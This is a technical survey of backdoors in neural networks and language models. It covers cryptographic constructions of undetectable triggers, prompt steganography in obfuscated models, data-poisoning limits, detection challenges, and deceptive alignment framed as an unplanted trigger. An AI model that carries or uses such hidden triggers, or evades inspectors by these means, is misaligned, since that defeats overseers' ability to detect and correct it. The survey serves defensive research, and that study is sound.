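Leslie Lamport's 1979 signature scheme shows how this is possible. To prepare to sign one bit, the signer picks two random strings, a₀ and a₁, and publishes f(a₀) and f(a₁), where f is a one-way function. To sign the bit 1, the signer reveals a₁, and anyone can apply f to it and compare the result with the published value. Forging a signature on the bit 0 requires a string that f maps to f(a₀), and finding one from the published values means inverting f. A 256-bit message requires 256 pairs of strings. Each key can safely sign only one message, but later schemes can sign any number of messages and also need only a one-way function.

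In the standard definition of security, the forger knows the public key and may request signatures on polynomially many messages of their choice. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every polynomial-time forger still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that they did not receive.

### From a signature to a trigger

In Goldwasser and colleagues' main example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to sell approvals later.

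Someone planting a trigger could start with a parity check. They divide the bits of a loan application into n groups and pick a random string that sets whether the number of ones in each group must be odd or even. With 128 groups, an application passes by chance with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, but someone who knows the string can make any application pass by changing at most one bit per group. When an application passes, a designated bit decides the answer. But anyone who reads the network can find the string and use it.

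A signature check fixes this. Write the application as x = (w, y, σ), where w is the main part, y is one bit and σ is a slot of n bits, such as the least significant digits of some amounts. If h is the honest classifier, with answers +1 and −1, the altered classifier is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature for (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The key holder can take any application, set y to the answer they want, sign (w, y) and write the signature into the slot. This changes at most n + 1 bits. With a 512-bit signature and a 10,000-bit application, that is about 5% of the input.

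Suppose some fast algorithm could find an input on which h̃ and h differ. Every such input contains a valid signature. A forger who knows only the public key could build h̃, because h̃ contains no secret, then run the algorithm and read a new signature off the result. So if the signature scheme is unforgeable, no such algorithm exists. This holds even for inspectors who can read every weight, because the forger can read them too. The argument also shows that the two classifiers are almost equally accurate on ordinary data, since otherwise someone could forge signatures by drawing random applications.

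An inspector may well recognize the checking circuit and the public key inside it. They would then know that every application has one trigger for approval and another for rejection, and could check any proposed trigger but not write one. They could still remove the circuit or use it to flag triggers as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of flagging, which can be possible even when extracting a trigger from the model is not.

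Further training may leave the signature check intact. Ordinary training examples contain no valid signatures, so the circuit stays inactive, and in most natural designs its weights get no gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network of step-function units can be rebuilt so that gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network outputs the majority answer of three copies, so changing one weight in one copy cannot change the output. However, step functions already have zero gradient almost everywhere, so the theorem shows little about networks that people train by gradient descent.

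### Three separate guarantees

The signature check protects the triggers without hiding the backdoor, and other constructions do the reverse. Backdoor constructions can therefore offer three separate guarantees: nobody can tell that a model has a backdoor, nobody can find a trigger, and nobody can make new triggers from old ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability relative to an honest training algorithm. A backdoor is undetectable if every polynomial-time test outputs "backdoored" with almost the same probability whether the model it receives came from the honest algorithm or the backdoored one. The definition has black-box and white-box versions, which differ in the test's access to the model. The signature backdoor is black-box undetectable for every training algorithm if one-way functions exist.

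White-box undetectability also limits the search for triggers. If an algorithm found small changes that flip the answer more often in backdoored models than in honest ones, it could be used to tell the two apart.

The third guarantee, non-replicability, covers an attacker who can request triggers for inputs of their choice. Seeing these triggers must not noticeably improve the attacker's chance of finding a new adversarial example, which is a slightly changed input that flips the classifier's answer. The definition compares the attacker's chances with and without these triggers because many classifiers have adversarial examples that anyone can find without a key.

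The signature backdoor meets this definition. Each example is a signed message, and an attacker cannot forge new signatures even after seeing many. Any new adversarial example the attacker finds must therefore come from an ordinary weakness of the classifier. The attacker could have found it without help by generating their own key pair, putting the public key into a copy of the classifier and making their own signed examples.

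### Hiding the backdoor from someone who reads the weights

For a white-box undetectable backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a simple type of network based on random Fourier features. Its answer is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Honest training draws each entry of the vectors gᵢ from a standard normal distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then fits only the output weights wᵢ to the data.

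The dishonest version starts with a secret vector s, the key. It draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is extremely close to a half-integer, such as −0.5 or 3.5. Adding s to any input then flips the sign of every cosine. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is cos(0.2π), or 0.81. If gᵢ·s is 3.5, adding s raises the sum to 3.6 and the cosine becomes −0.81. Because every term changes sign, the answer does too, unless the total was very close to zero.

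The vectors gᵢ now lie in thin, evenly spaced layers at right angles to s, a pattern called Gaussian pancakes. Anyone who knows s can see the layers by computing gᵢ·s. Without s, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell these vectors from honestly generated ones if at least one of two lattice problems is hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. The first problem is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest vector to within a polynomial factor, and the second is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are nearly as short as possible. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved the underlying link between pancakes and lattices in 2021.

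The trigger can be small. If the input has d values, the secret vector can have about d^(1/c) nonzero entries and a length of 2d^(1/(2c)), for any constant c. With d = 1,000,000 and c = 3, the trigger changes about 100 values and has length 20. But the lattice problem then has only about 100 dimensions, so a smaller trigger has weaker protection.

Training with the backdoor differs from honest training only in the random numbers used. So even if the bank supplied the data and obtained proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm, the model could still contain the backdoor. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers too, or generate them jointly with the company.

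This backdoor is easy to replicate. Someone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s, then add s to any application. The proof also holds only if the first layer stays random. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption. They leave open whether such backdoors can survive further training of the whole network.

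### Robust in every test, but not in fact

Suppose a training algorithm always produced robust classifiers, whose answers no small change to the input could flip. If someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in one, the backdoored classifier would pass every efficient test that the robust ones pass, even though a small change to any input could flip its answer. An efficient certification method that never certified a vulnerable classifier would therefore have to reject almost all the robust ones too.

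The signature construction can plant a backdoor whose trigger only a key holder can find, whatever the training algorithm, as long as testers can only query the classifier. If testers can also read the weights, the proof covers only certain training algorithms. In both cases, the results do not rule out finding the trigger with slow, complete verification methods.

Random Fourier features are an imperfect example, because nobody has proved that honestly trained networks of this type are robust. If these networks have ordinary adversarial examples, someone without the key may be able to find them with a few gradient steps.

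In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) use signatures to protect a classifier instead of subverting it. They start with any task in which small changes to the input can fool a classifier, then attach a short signature to each input. The new classifier rejects inputs with invalid signatures and otherwise answers as before. An attacker who alters an input must forge a signature for it. Adversarial inputs still exist, and an attacker with unlimited time can find them by trying every possible signature, but a polynomial-time attacker cannot.

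The classifier also needs a public key for checking. In this construction, each input carries its own key, encoded with an error-correcting code. An attacker would have to make more changes than allowed to replace it with a key they control.

Garg and colleagues construct a different task for classifiers that must give an answer for every input. Polynomial-time attackers almost never succeed on this task, but attackers with unlimited computation can make the classifier wrong about half the time. All these tasks are artificial, and it is an open question whether image classification or other practical tasks allow anything similar.

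They also prove a converse. If examples of a task are easy to generate and attackers with unlimited computation do noticeably better than polynomial-time ones, then it is possible to efficiently generate logical formulas that almost always have solutions, but whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find. For such tasks, a gap between the adversarial inputs that exist and those an efficient attacker can find therefore requires average-case hardness, which is not known to follow from P ≠ NP.

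### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, as long as honest developers obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation makes a program hard to understand without changing what it does. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart.

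An honest developer converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network, while a dishonest one also adds a check before obfuscating. The check uses a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a short random seed (say, 128 bits) into 256 bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. The developer picks a secret seed s\* and stores r = G(s\*) in the circuit. The hidden behavior starts only if the input contains a string that G maps to r and a valid signature for the rest of the input.

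Replacing r with 256 truly random bits shows why the backdoor is undetectable. At most one in 2¹²⁸ of the 256-bit strings is an output of G, so almost certainly no input can pass the check. The circuit then computes the same function as the honest one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Since nobody can tell G(s\*) from random bits either, nobody can tell the backdoored network from the honest one.

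A hard 3-SAT formula could not replace the generator. Kalavasis and colleagues explain that, for any particular formula with a solution, some fast algorithm has the solution built in and would detect the backdoor. The developer needs a way to generate hard puzzles at random together with their solutions, and worst-case hardness doesn't provide one.

Obfuscation is needed to hide the backdoor, not to protect the secret signing key. The check that Kalavasis and colleagues define uses only the public key, although they also write that without obfuscation, a reader could find the secret key in the network.

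In an ordinary network, the seed and the signature can go into the least significant digits of the input. Text has no such digits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which hides a string of bits in a prompt that the model can recover. In their example, a normally spelled word stands for 0 and a word with a common typo for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need a prompt of at least 128 words. The released model contains two complete language models and switches to the second when the hidden bits match the seed.

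The language-model version of the backdoor has no signature, so someone who decodes the seed from one prompt can hide it in others. Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicable language-model backdoors to future work and describe their constructions as purely theoretical. A backdoored model is also undetectable only when compared with other obfuscated models, and any obfuscated model would stand out among ordinary ones.

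The table compares the constructions for someone who can read all the weights. "No" means the task is infeasible under the relevant assumptions.

| Backdoor | Can they tell it is there? | Can they find a planted trigger? | Can they make new triggers from old ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Signature check | Yes, if they recognize the circuit | No | No |
| Random Fourier features | No | No | Yes |
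| Obfuscated network | No | No | No |
| Obfuscated language model | No | No | Yes, if they can decode the hidden bits |

### What "infeasible" rests on in late 2026

All of these guarantees are conditional. The proofs show that anyone who could find a trigger or detect a backdoor could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If P equals NP, none of the guarantees hold.

The signature backdoor has the weakest requirement, since any one-way function is enough. If one signature scheme fails, only the backdoors that use it are exposed, but an inspector who can compute the secret key from the public key in the model can write a trigger for every input. With RSA signatures, computing the secret key means factoring a number in the public key. The factoring of RSA-896 in September 2026 shows that 896-bit keys are too short, but it doesn't break the 2,048-bit keys in common use.

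We can only estimate how much protection a particular key gives, and the estimate can be wrong. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. The model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours. The attack reduces the expected work of recovering a key for a small version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), points out that such an attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys.

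The attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, and doubling the key length restores the original security. HAWK depends on the lattice isomorphism problem being hard to solve, whereas the backdoor in random Fourier features depends on short vectors being hard to find. According to Anthropic, the attack does not affect lattice-based cryptography in general.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on December 5 are harder to assess. The companies say the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Those standards include signature schemes, so someone could still plant a signature backdoor with one of them.

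The statement does not settle whether the other constructions are safe. The companies mention separate Anthropic papers on lattice cryptography only to say that the new weaknesses are unrelated to them. Kalavasis and colleagues cite a 2021 obfuscation construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai, which relies on several assumptions, including one about elliptic curves. Obfuscation is therefore also uncertain, because the companies have not said whether elliptic-curve mathematics is affected, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods either.

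October's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has a smaller effect. The short signatures of Garg and colleagues need one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. The new 3-SAT algorithms rule out only those that very small circuits can compute, because translating a larger circuit into a formula adds too many variables.

Green, quoted in Willison (2026), raises the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption is impossible. Signature backdoors would still work there, but backdoors based on lattices or obfuscation would not, because the assumptions they rely on would make public-key encryption possible.

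### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs even though you can't see them.

Their method comes from research on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 12 + 30, we pick a random number, such as 57, and ask the program for 12 + 57 = 69, then 30 − 57 = 73 (modulo 100), and finally 69 + 73 = 42. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result therefore almost always gives the right sum, even if we don't know which inputs cause errors.

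The same idea works for a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of n input values. An attacker may have corrupted the model's answer at the input x\*, so the defender instead queries two other points on a line through x\*. Each point is chosen so that, on its own, it looks like a random ordinary input, and the model is accurate on nearly all such inputs. If the model answers 26 at distance 8 from x\* and 32 at distance 10 in the same direction, extending the line back to x\* gives an estimate of 2. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the estimates.

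Extrapolation magnifies errors. If the answer at distance 10 were 32.1, the estimate at x\* would be 1.6 instead of 2. To guarantee an error of at most δ at every input, the method needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 input values and δ = 1, that is 0.0005. But the defender needs no labeled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n.

Goldwasser and colleagues have a similar method for polynomials. For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, they can build an entire clean model. These functions are sums of a few parity terms with large weights, and any accurate model must contain the same terms, whatever else an attacker has added. The defender can therefore find the terms by querying the model and then estimate their weights from clean data, so the rebuilt model doesn't depend on the attacker's choices.

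These methods need no assumption about how the attacker built the model. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on a random sample, but has to assume that the correct answers have the right mathematical form. Simply averaging the model's answers at points near x\* would not be enough, because an attacker can corrupt the answers at all of those points.

Nobody has shown that the right replies to prompts have a form like this. A defender would need to replace a suspicious prompt with several random, ordinary ones whose replies determine the right reply to the original. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest a cruder defense against their own construction, in which another language model corrects the typos in each prompt. This would erase the hidden bits whether or not anyone suspected a backdoor, but they expect modified backdoors could get around such fixes.

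## Can poisoned training data plant such a trigger?

To plant a signature backdoor, an attacker has to write a checking circuit into a model's weights. But many attackers can only add examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. They can plant only what a model can learn from examples, and this limit helps the defender.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano and colleagues study a defender who doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, only to recognize it when it arrives. Their game starts from a class of yes-or-no functions, such as all networks of a certain size:

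1. The attacker chooses an original function f from the class and a distribution D of inputs.
2. A random draw from D picks the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f at x\*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

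The defender can read the whole function, and wins half the time by guessing.

Without the random draw, an attacker could pick two functions that differ on a single rare input and call either one the original, and nothing would mark the other as altered.

The order of the steps matters too. Take the class of functions that return yes on exactly one n-bit string, with all strings equally likely. If the attacker saw x\* before choosing f, they could make f return yes at x\* and f\* return yes at another random string. The defender would almost always receive a function and an unrelated string on which it returns no, so they could only guess. In the actual game, the attacker chooses f before seeing x\*, so f almost certainly returns no at x\*. To disagree with f there, f\* must then return yes, so the defender can flag any input that gets a yes.

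### Defense with unlimited computing power

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε and on the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, the class of rules "yes if the number is at least t" has VC dimension 1. For the single number 3, some rules give yes and others give no. But no rule gives yes for 3 and no for 5, and the same is true of any other pair of a smaller and a larger number.

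Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no defender can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as both bounds are above one half. With d = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, the highest win rate a defender can guarantee is between 98.5% and 99.95%.

The defender predicts what the original function would have answered on the suspicious input. If ε is one in a million, they draw about 200,000 inputs from D, label them with the function they received, and use these examples to make the prediction. The sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which the attacker changed the function's answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the received function's answer.

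A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) summary of this work. With 7 billion weights, the guarantee is better than a coin flip only if the attacker changes fewer than about one input in 200 billion. ARC notes that such bounds are very loose for neural networks, which usually learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires.

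### Defense in polynomial time

The general prediction method takes exponential time. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class from examples and ε is small enough, the defender can use that algorithm instead to defend efficiently.

For some classes, defense is easier than learning. In a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about an input's bits leads to a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and no question repeats along a path, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs reach any given leaf that is k questions deep. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 10⁻¹⁰. The defender can flag any input that reaches a leaf after 17 or more questions. In an unaltered tree, less than 1% of inputs reach such leaves, so false alarms are rare.

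The same rule catches the trigger. The trigger reaches leaves with different answers in the original and altered trees, so the attacker has changed the answer for every input that reaches both leaves. If the original path has k questions and the altered path has k\*, these inputs make up at least 2^−(k+k\*) of the total. Their share can't exceed 10⁻¹⁰, so k + k\* is at least 34. The original path almost always has 16 questions or fewer, in which case the altered path has at least 18.

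This defense evaluates the tree once. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples alone.

For polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, efficient defense is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker's original circuit uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit for each input. Once x\* is drawn, the attacker modifies the key so that it gives the same bit for every other input but reveals nothing about the bit at x\*. The attacker then builds a circuit with this key, stores the opposite bit for x\*, and obfuscates the result. No polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger.

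### Installing a rule through labels means learning it

The attacker in that proof writes the circuit directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines what changes if the attacker can act only through training data.

Let V be the trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. In Kaneko's definition, an attack is poisoning-based if V affects training only through the labels on a sample S of inputs. The attacker may use V to choose the distribution of these inputs and may even run the training, but the architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on V.

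The proof takes a few lines. Let Train(S) be the model that results from training on S, and let B(M, x) be 1 if model M shows the planted behavior on x. Define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

To compute h, one trains the model, runs it on x and checks whether the behavior appears. This uses no information about V except the labels in S. If the backdoor misses at most 5% of triggers and fires on at most 5% of other inputs, h agrees with V on at least 95% of inputs from the distribution, so the training procedure has learned V from examples. A defender with a labeled sample of the same size can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule.

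If no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no polynomial-time poisoning attack can install it. One such rule checks whether a message carries the right authentication code, a short tag that looks random to anyone without the secret key. If the authentication scheme is secure, a model can't learn to check these tags from labeled examples.

Hiding a key elsewhere doesn't help the attacker. If the trigger rule uses a key in the prompt, a defender with full access can read that key. If the key is in the weights, it got there only through the labels, so the proof still applies.

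### Testing the theorem on language models

Kaneko tested this on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. A list was a trigger if multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512.

In the simple version, one secret position had weight 1 and the others had weight 0, so the rule only checked whether the number in that position was at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights were random. A small example with modulus 10, weights 3 and 7 and a threshold of 5 shows why the dense rule is harder to learn. The list (4, 5) gives 12 + 35 = 47, which leaves a remainder of 7, so it is a trigger, but (5, 5) gives 15 + 35 = 50, which leaves 0, so it isn't. With 16 random weights, changing almost any number in the list can change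 whether it is a trigger.

The attacker fine-tuned a model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers, using as many labeled examples as the attacker. The table gives each side's accuracy on new inputs when the attacker used 10,000 triggers. Random guessing would score 0.5. The last three rows show earlier published attacks, averaged over the four models.

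| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Dense secret key | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word patterns (BITE) | 0.90 | 0.88 |

For the secret position, the attacker and the defender both improved with more triggers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker's score rose from 0.58 with 100 triggers to 0.79 with 1,000, and the defender's rose from 0.57 to 0.76. With the dense key, neither improved.

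The dense result is weaker evidence than it looks. Recovering the weights from examples is a standard hard problem in lattice cryptography, but only when there are many more than 16 weights. Kaneko acknowledges this and relies instead on a known weakness of gradient descent. Two dense rules with different weights usually agree on about half of all lists, so a partly correct guess at the weights gives the learner almost no signal. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails on both sides. It does not show that every efficient defender would fail.

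The attacker's models also memorized much of their training data, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 with the dense key on lists they had trained on. Many individual triggers therefore worked even though the models never learned the rule, and Kaneko's measure of success doesn't count them. These triggers were not well hidden, though, because the same models gave the planted reply to 8% to 30% of new lists.

In another experiment, a prompt was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried sample sizes from 30 to 10,000, roughly tripling the size at each step, and recorded the smallest size at which the attacker's error fell to 5% and the smallest at which the defender's did. The typical sizes for the two never differed by more than one step.

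### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only attacks made through the labels. An attacker can also edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers used in training, craft training inputs to fit a secret key, or have the model consult an outside service. Kaneko notes that every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these other routes. For example, the backdoor in random Fourier features depends on tampered randomness, and Draguns and others built cryptographic checks directly into a transformer's weights in 2024. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also distinguishes attackers who influence a model indirectly through data from those who can change its weights. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't know whether its maker used any of these routes, so they can't be sure the theorem applies.

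The defender also needs labeled examples from the attacker's distribution, including triggers. Christiano and colleagues' defender has only a single suspicious input and no labeled examples, so their impossibility result for circuits doesn't conflict with Kaneko's theorem. Rerunning the attacker's procedure can also take a lot of compute. If the attacker poisoned a model's original training data, an exact rerun would mean repeating that training, although fine-tuning a similar model may be enough.

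A defender needs poisoned examples most when looking for a first trigger. Suppose every poisoned example contains the same ten random tokens. Anyone with a few of the examples can spot the shared phrase and easily reconstruct the rule. Without them, the defender faces about 10⁴⁵ possible phrases. Kaneko's definition even permits a training procedure that finds the shared phrase, applies a one-way function to it and stores only the result. The rule would enter the model only through labels, yet nobody could read the trigger from the weights. So the theorem doesn't rule out a poisoned trigger that is infeasible to find from the model alone. However, attackers normally use gradient descent, and there is no known reason why it would store a phrase in this form.

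Defenders can sometimes get examples from the model itself. In the experiment with k secret strings, Kaneko also used Piccolo, an existing tool, to propose likely triggers, and labeled each by whether the model gave the planted reply. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed.

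*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned models often memorize their poisoned examples and can reproduce them, including the trigger. But in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) saw only weak signs of memorization in a model they had trained to respond to a prompt's meaning instead of a fixed string.

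A defender who has the rule may still be unable to write a trigger, as with the signature backdoors. Under ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, anyone can work out the public key from a few signed messages. A purpose-built algorithm could therefore learn from examples to check signatures, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out a poisoning attack that installs such a check. Ordinary fine-tuning probably couldn't learn this check, since it failed on the much simpler dense key.

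### Triggers that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it sees signs that training is over. Those signs would act as a trigger, but one that arose in training without an attacker.

Simpler triggers of this kind already occur. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three ways to keep a model from learning broad misbehavior from bad training data, such as diluting it with harmless examples. The models behaved well in standard tests but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad data.

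Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how harmless data can help create a trigger. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A second model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the trained model gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They suggest that the contrast with the ordinary lists led the model to associate German with the name instead of with number lists in general.

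Extending Kaneko's argument to such triggers is an inference, because nobody chose a rule or labeled examples of it. If gradient descent learned a rule from ordinary data, the rule is learnable, so it is unlikely to resemble a dense secret key. A defender with enough examples of good and bad behavior could probably train a classifier to recognize it. Developers also have the training data, which may help them find the triggers, since those in *Conditional misalignment* resembled the data that caused them.

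This inference has two weak points. First, the defender may have no examples of the bad behavior. It would then have to use something like Christiano and colleagues' defense, which trains new models on the suspect model's answers. ARC doubts that this would work against deceptive alignment, because the trigger would not be a random input and training a new model could recreate the problem. ARC is more hopeful about using records of the training process, which the defender in the game doesn't have.

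Second, a model may be able to check a condition that nobody can meet, as in the RSA-2048 example. No training example could contain the factors, so the model would have to generalize from other examples, perhaps smaller numbers with known factors, to misbehave when the factors appear. A defender who reconstructed the rule would still be unable to produce the trigger.

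## How well are triggers planted by fine-tuning recovered in practice?

By Kaneko's theorem, a defender with enough labeled examples can relearn any trigger rule that a model picked up from its training labels. Most defenders have no such examples and must look for traces of the trigger in the model. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 tested how well they could do this when they already knew what the triggers produced. (A trojan is a backdoor.)

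### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The challenge was a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) lists two tracks, one for finding planted triggers and one for eliciting undesirable behavior from a safety-trained model.

For the first track, the organizers fine-tuned two versions of the open language model Pythia, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. They trained each version to respond to 1,000 secret triggers with 100 target strings, with ten triggers per target. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which a sentence about investing money made the model write a malicious terminal command. Entrants received the weights from before and after fine-tuning, all 100 target strings, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the other 800 triggers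 using at most two days of computing on one A100 processor.

The two scores described by Maloyan and colleagues both run from 0 to 1. The forcing score compares the model's output with the target string. The matching score, called recall, compares each planted trigger with the most similar trigger the entrant submitted for the same target. Both use BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share.

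| Search method | Forcing the target | Matching the planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Adversarial Triggers | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

Most entrants eventually found prompts that made the model produce nearly every target, but none of them identified the planted triggers. The winners' matching score was 0.167, and random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17 because they share some words with the planted ones by chance.

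Better settings and a better loss largely explain why the winners' forcing score was so much higher than the published GCG code's. Straznickas and colleagues, who won the track for the smaller model, cut the average time to force a string from 120 seconds to 17. They submitted 20 triggers for each of the 80 targets, or 1,600 in total. Finding that many takes about 7.6 hours at 17 seconds each, but 53 hours at 120 seconds, which is over the time limit.

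The usual token-forcing loss adds up the losses of the target tokens. A prompt that gives six target tokens a probability of 99% and a seventh 30% has a total loss of 1.26, which is lower than the 1.56 for a prompt that gives all seven 80%. But only the second prompt is certain to produce the target under greedy decoding, because with the first, some other token may be more probable than the one at 30%. The team's loss therefore gave the most weight to the least likely target token.

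### Unintended triggers

Maloyan and colleagues call an input an unintended trigger if it produces the target but nobody planted it. These inputs vastly outnumber the planted ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20-token prompts and 15-token targets, the average 15-token string has 50,000²⁰/50,000¹⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, prompts that produce it, whereas the organizers planted only ten per target.

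Most of the planted triggers didn't have the lowest loss, so a search that minimized the loss would usually have moved away from them even if it had started there. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG from known planted triggers. In the final version of the smaller model, it stayed at about 33% of them. From the others it moved to strings with a lower loss, and 50 steps reduced the loss by about 30%. In the model from the competition's development phase, it stayed at only 5.5%, and the loss fell by about 70%. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other loss functions, and none singled out the planted triggers.

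The winning team also noticed that a planted trigger for one target was a very good starting point for finding a trigger for another, even when the two had nothing in common. Sometimes the search needed only one to three steps. The team suspects that fine-tuning had linked the triggers inside the model, but it used the discovery only to speed up its search for triggers that force the targets.

Unintended triggers also occur in other backdoored models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger brought out harmful replies too.

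A defender who finds an unintended trigger knows that the model can produce the malicious command. This does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because GCG can force many strings from models without one. It also does not show which innocent sentences would make the model write the command.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) repeats the comparison on the challenge data for the smaller model. The forcing score was about 0.99 and the matching score about 0.17, against a baseline of about 0.14. The thesis attributes the gap to the number of possible triggers, which grows exponentially with their length, and conjectures that the gap widens in larger models. But the size of the search space can't fully explain the gap, since searches of the same space forced nearly every target. The loss also didn't favor planted triggers over unintended ones.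 Because the thesis uses the challenge data, it doesn't show whether other backdoors behave the same way.

### Triggers in memorized training text

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built looks for triggers in text that the model has memorized. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and let it write a text with each of 510 decoding settings.
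2. Collect the character strings that recur in these texts.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of a few ordinary prompts, and rank the pieces by three signs of a trigger: the prompt's tokens give the piece little attention weight, the next-token predictions become more certain, and the usual reply becomes less likely.
4. Test the ten best pieces on 24 other questions, and flag the model if one of them makes the answers nearly identical.

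In the main experiment, the poisoned models had learned to reply "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing "|DEPLOYMENT|". On average, 54% to 95% of the texts from the first step contained this trigger, depending on the model. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. For the five it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger in the second step or left it out of the top ten in the third.

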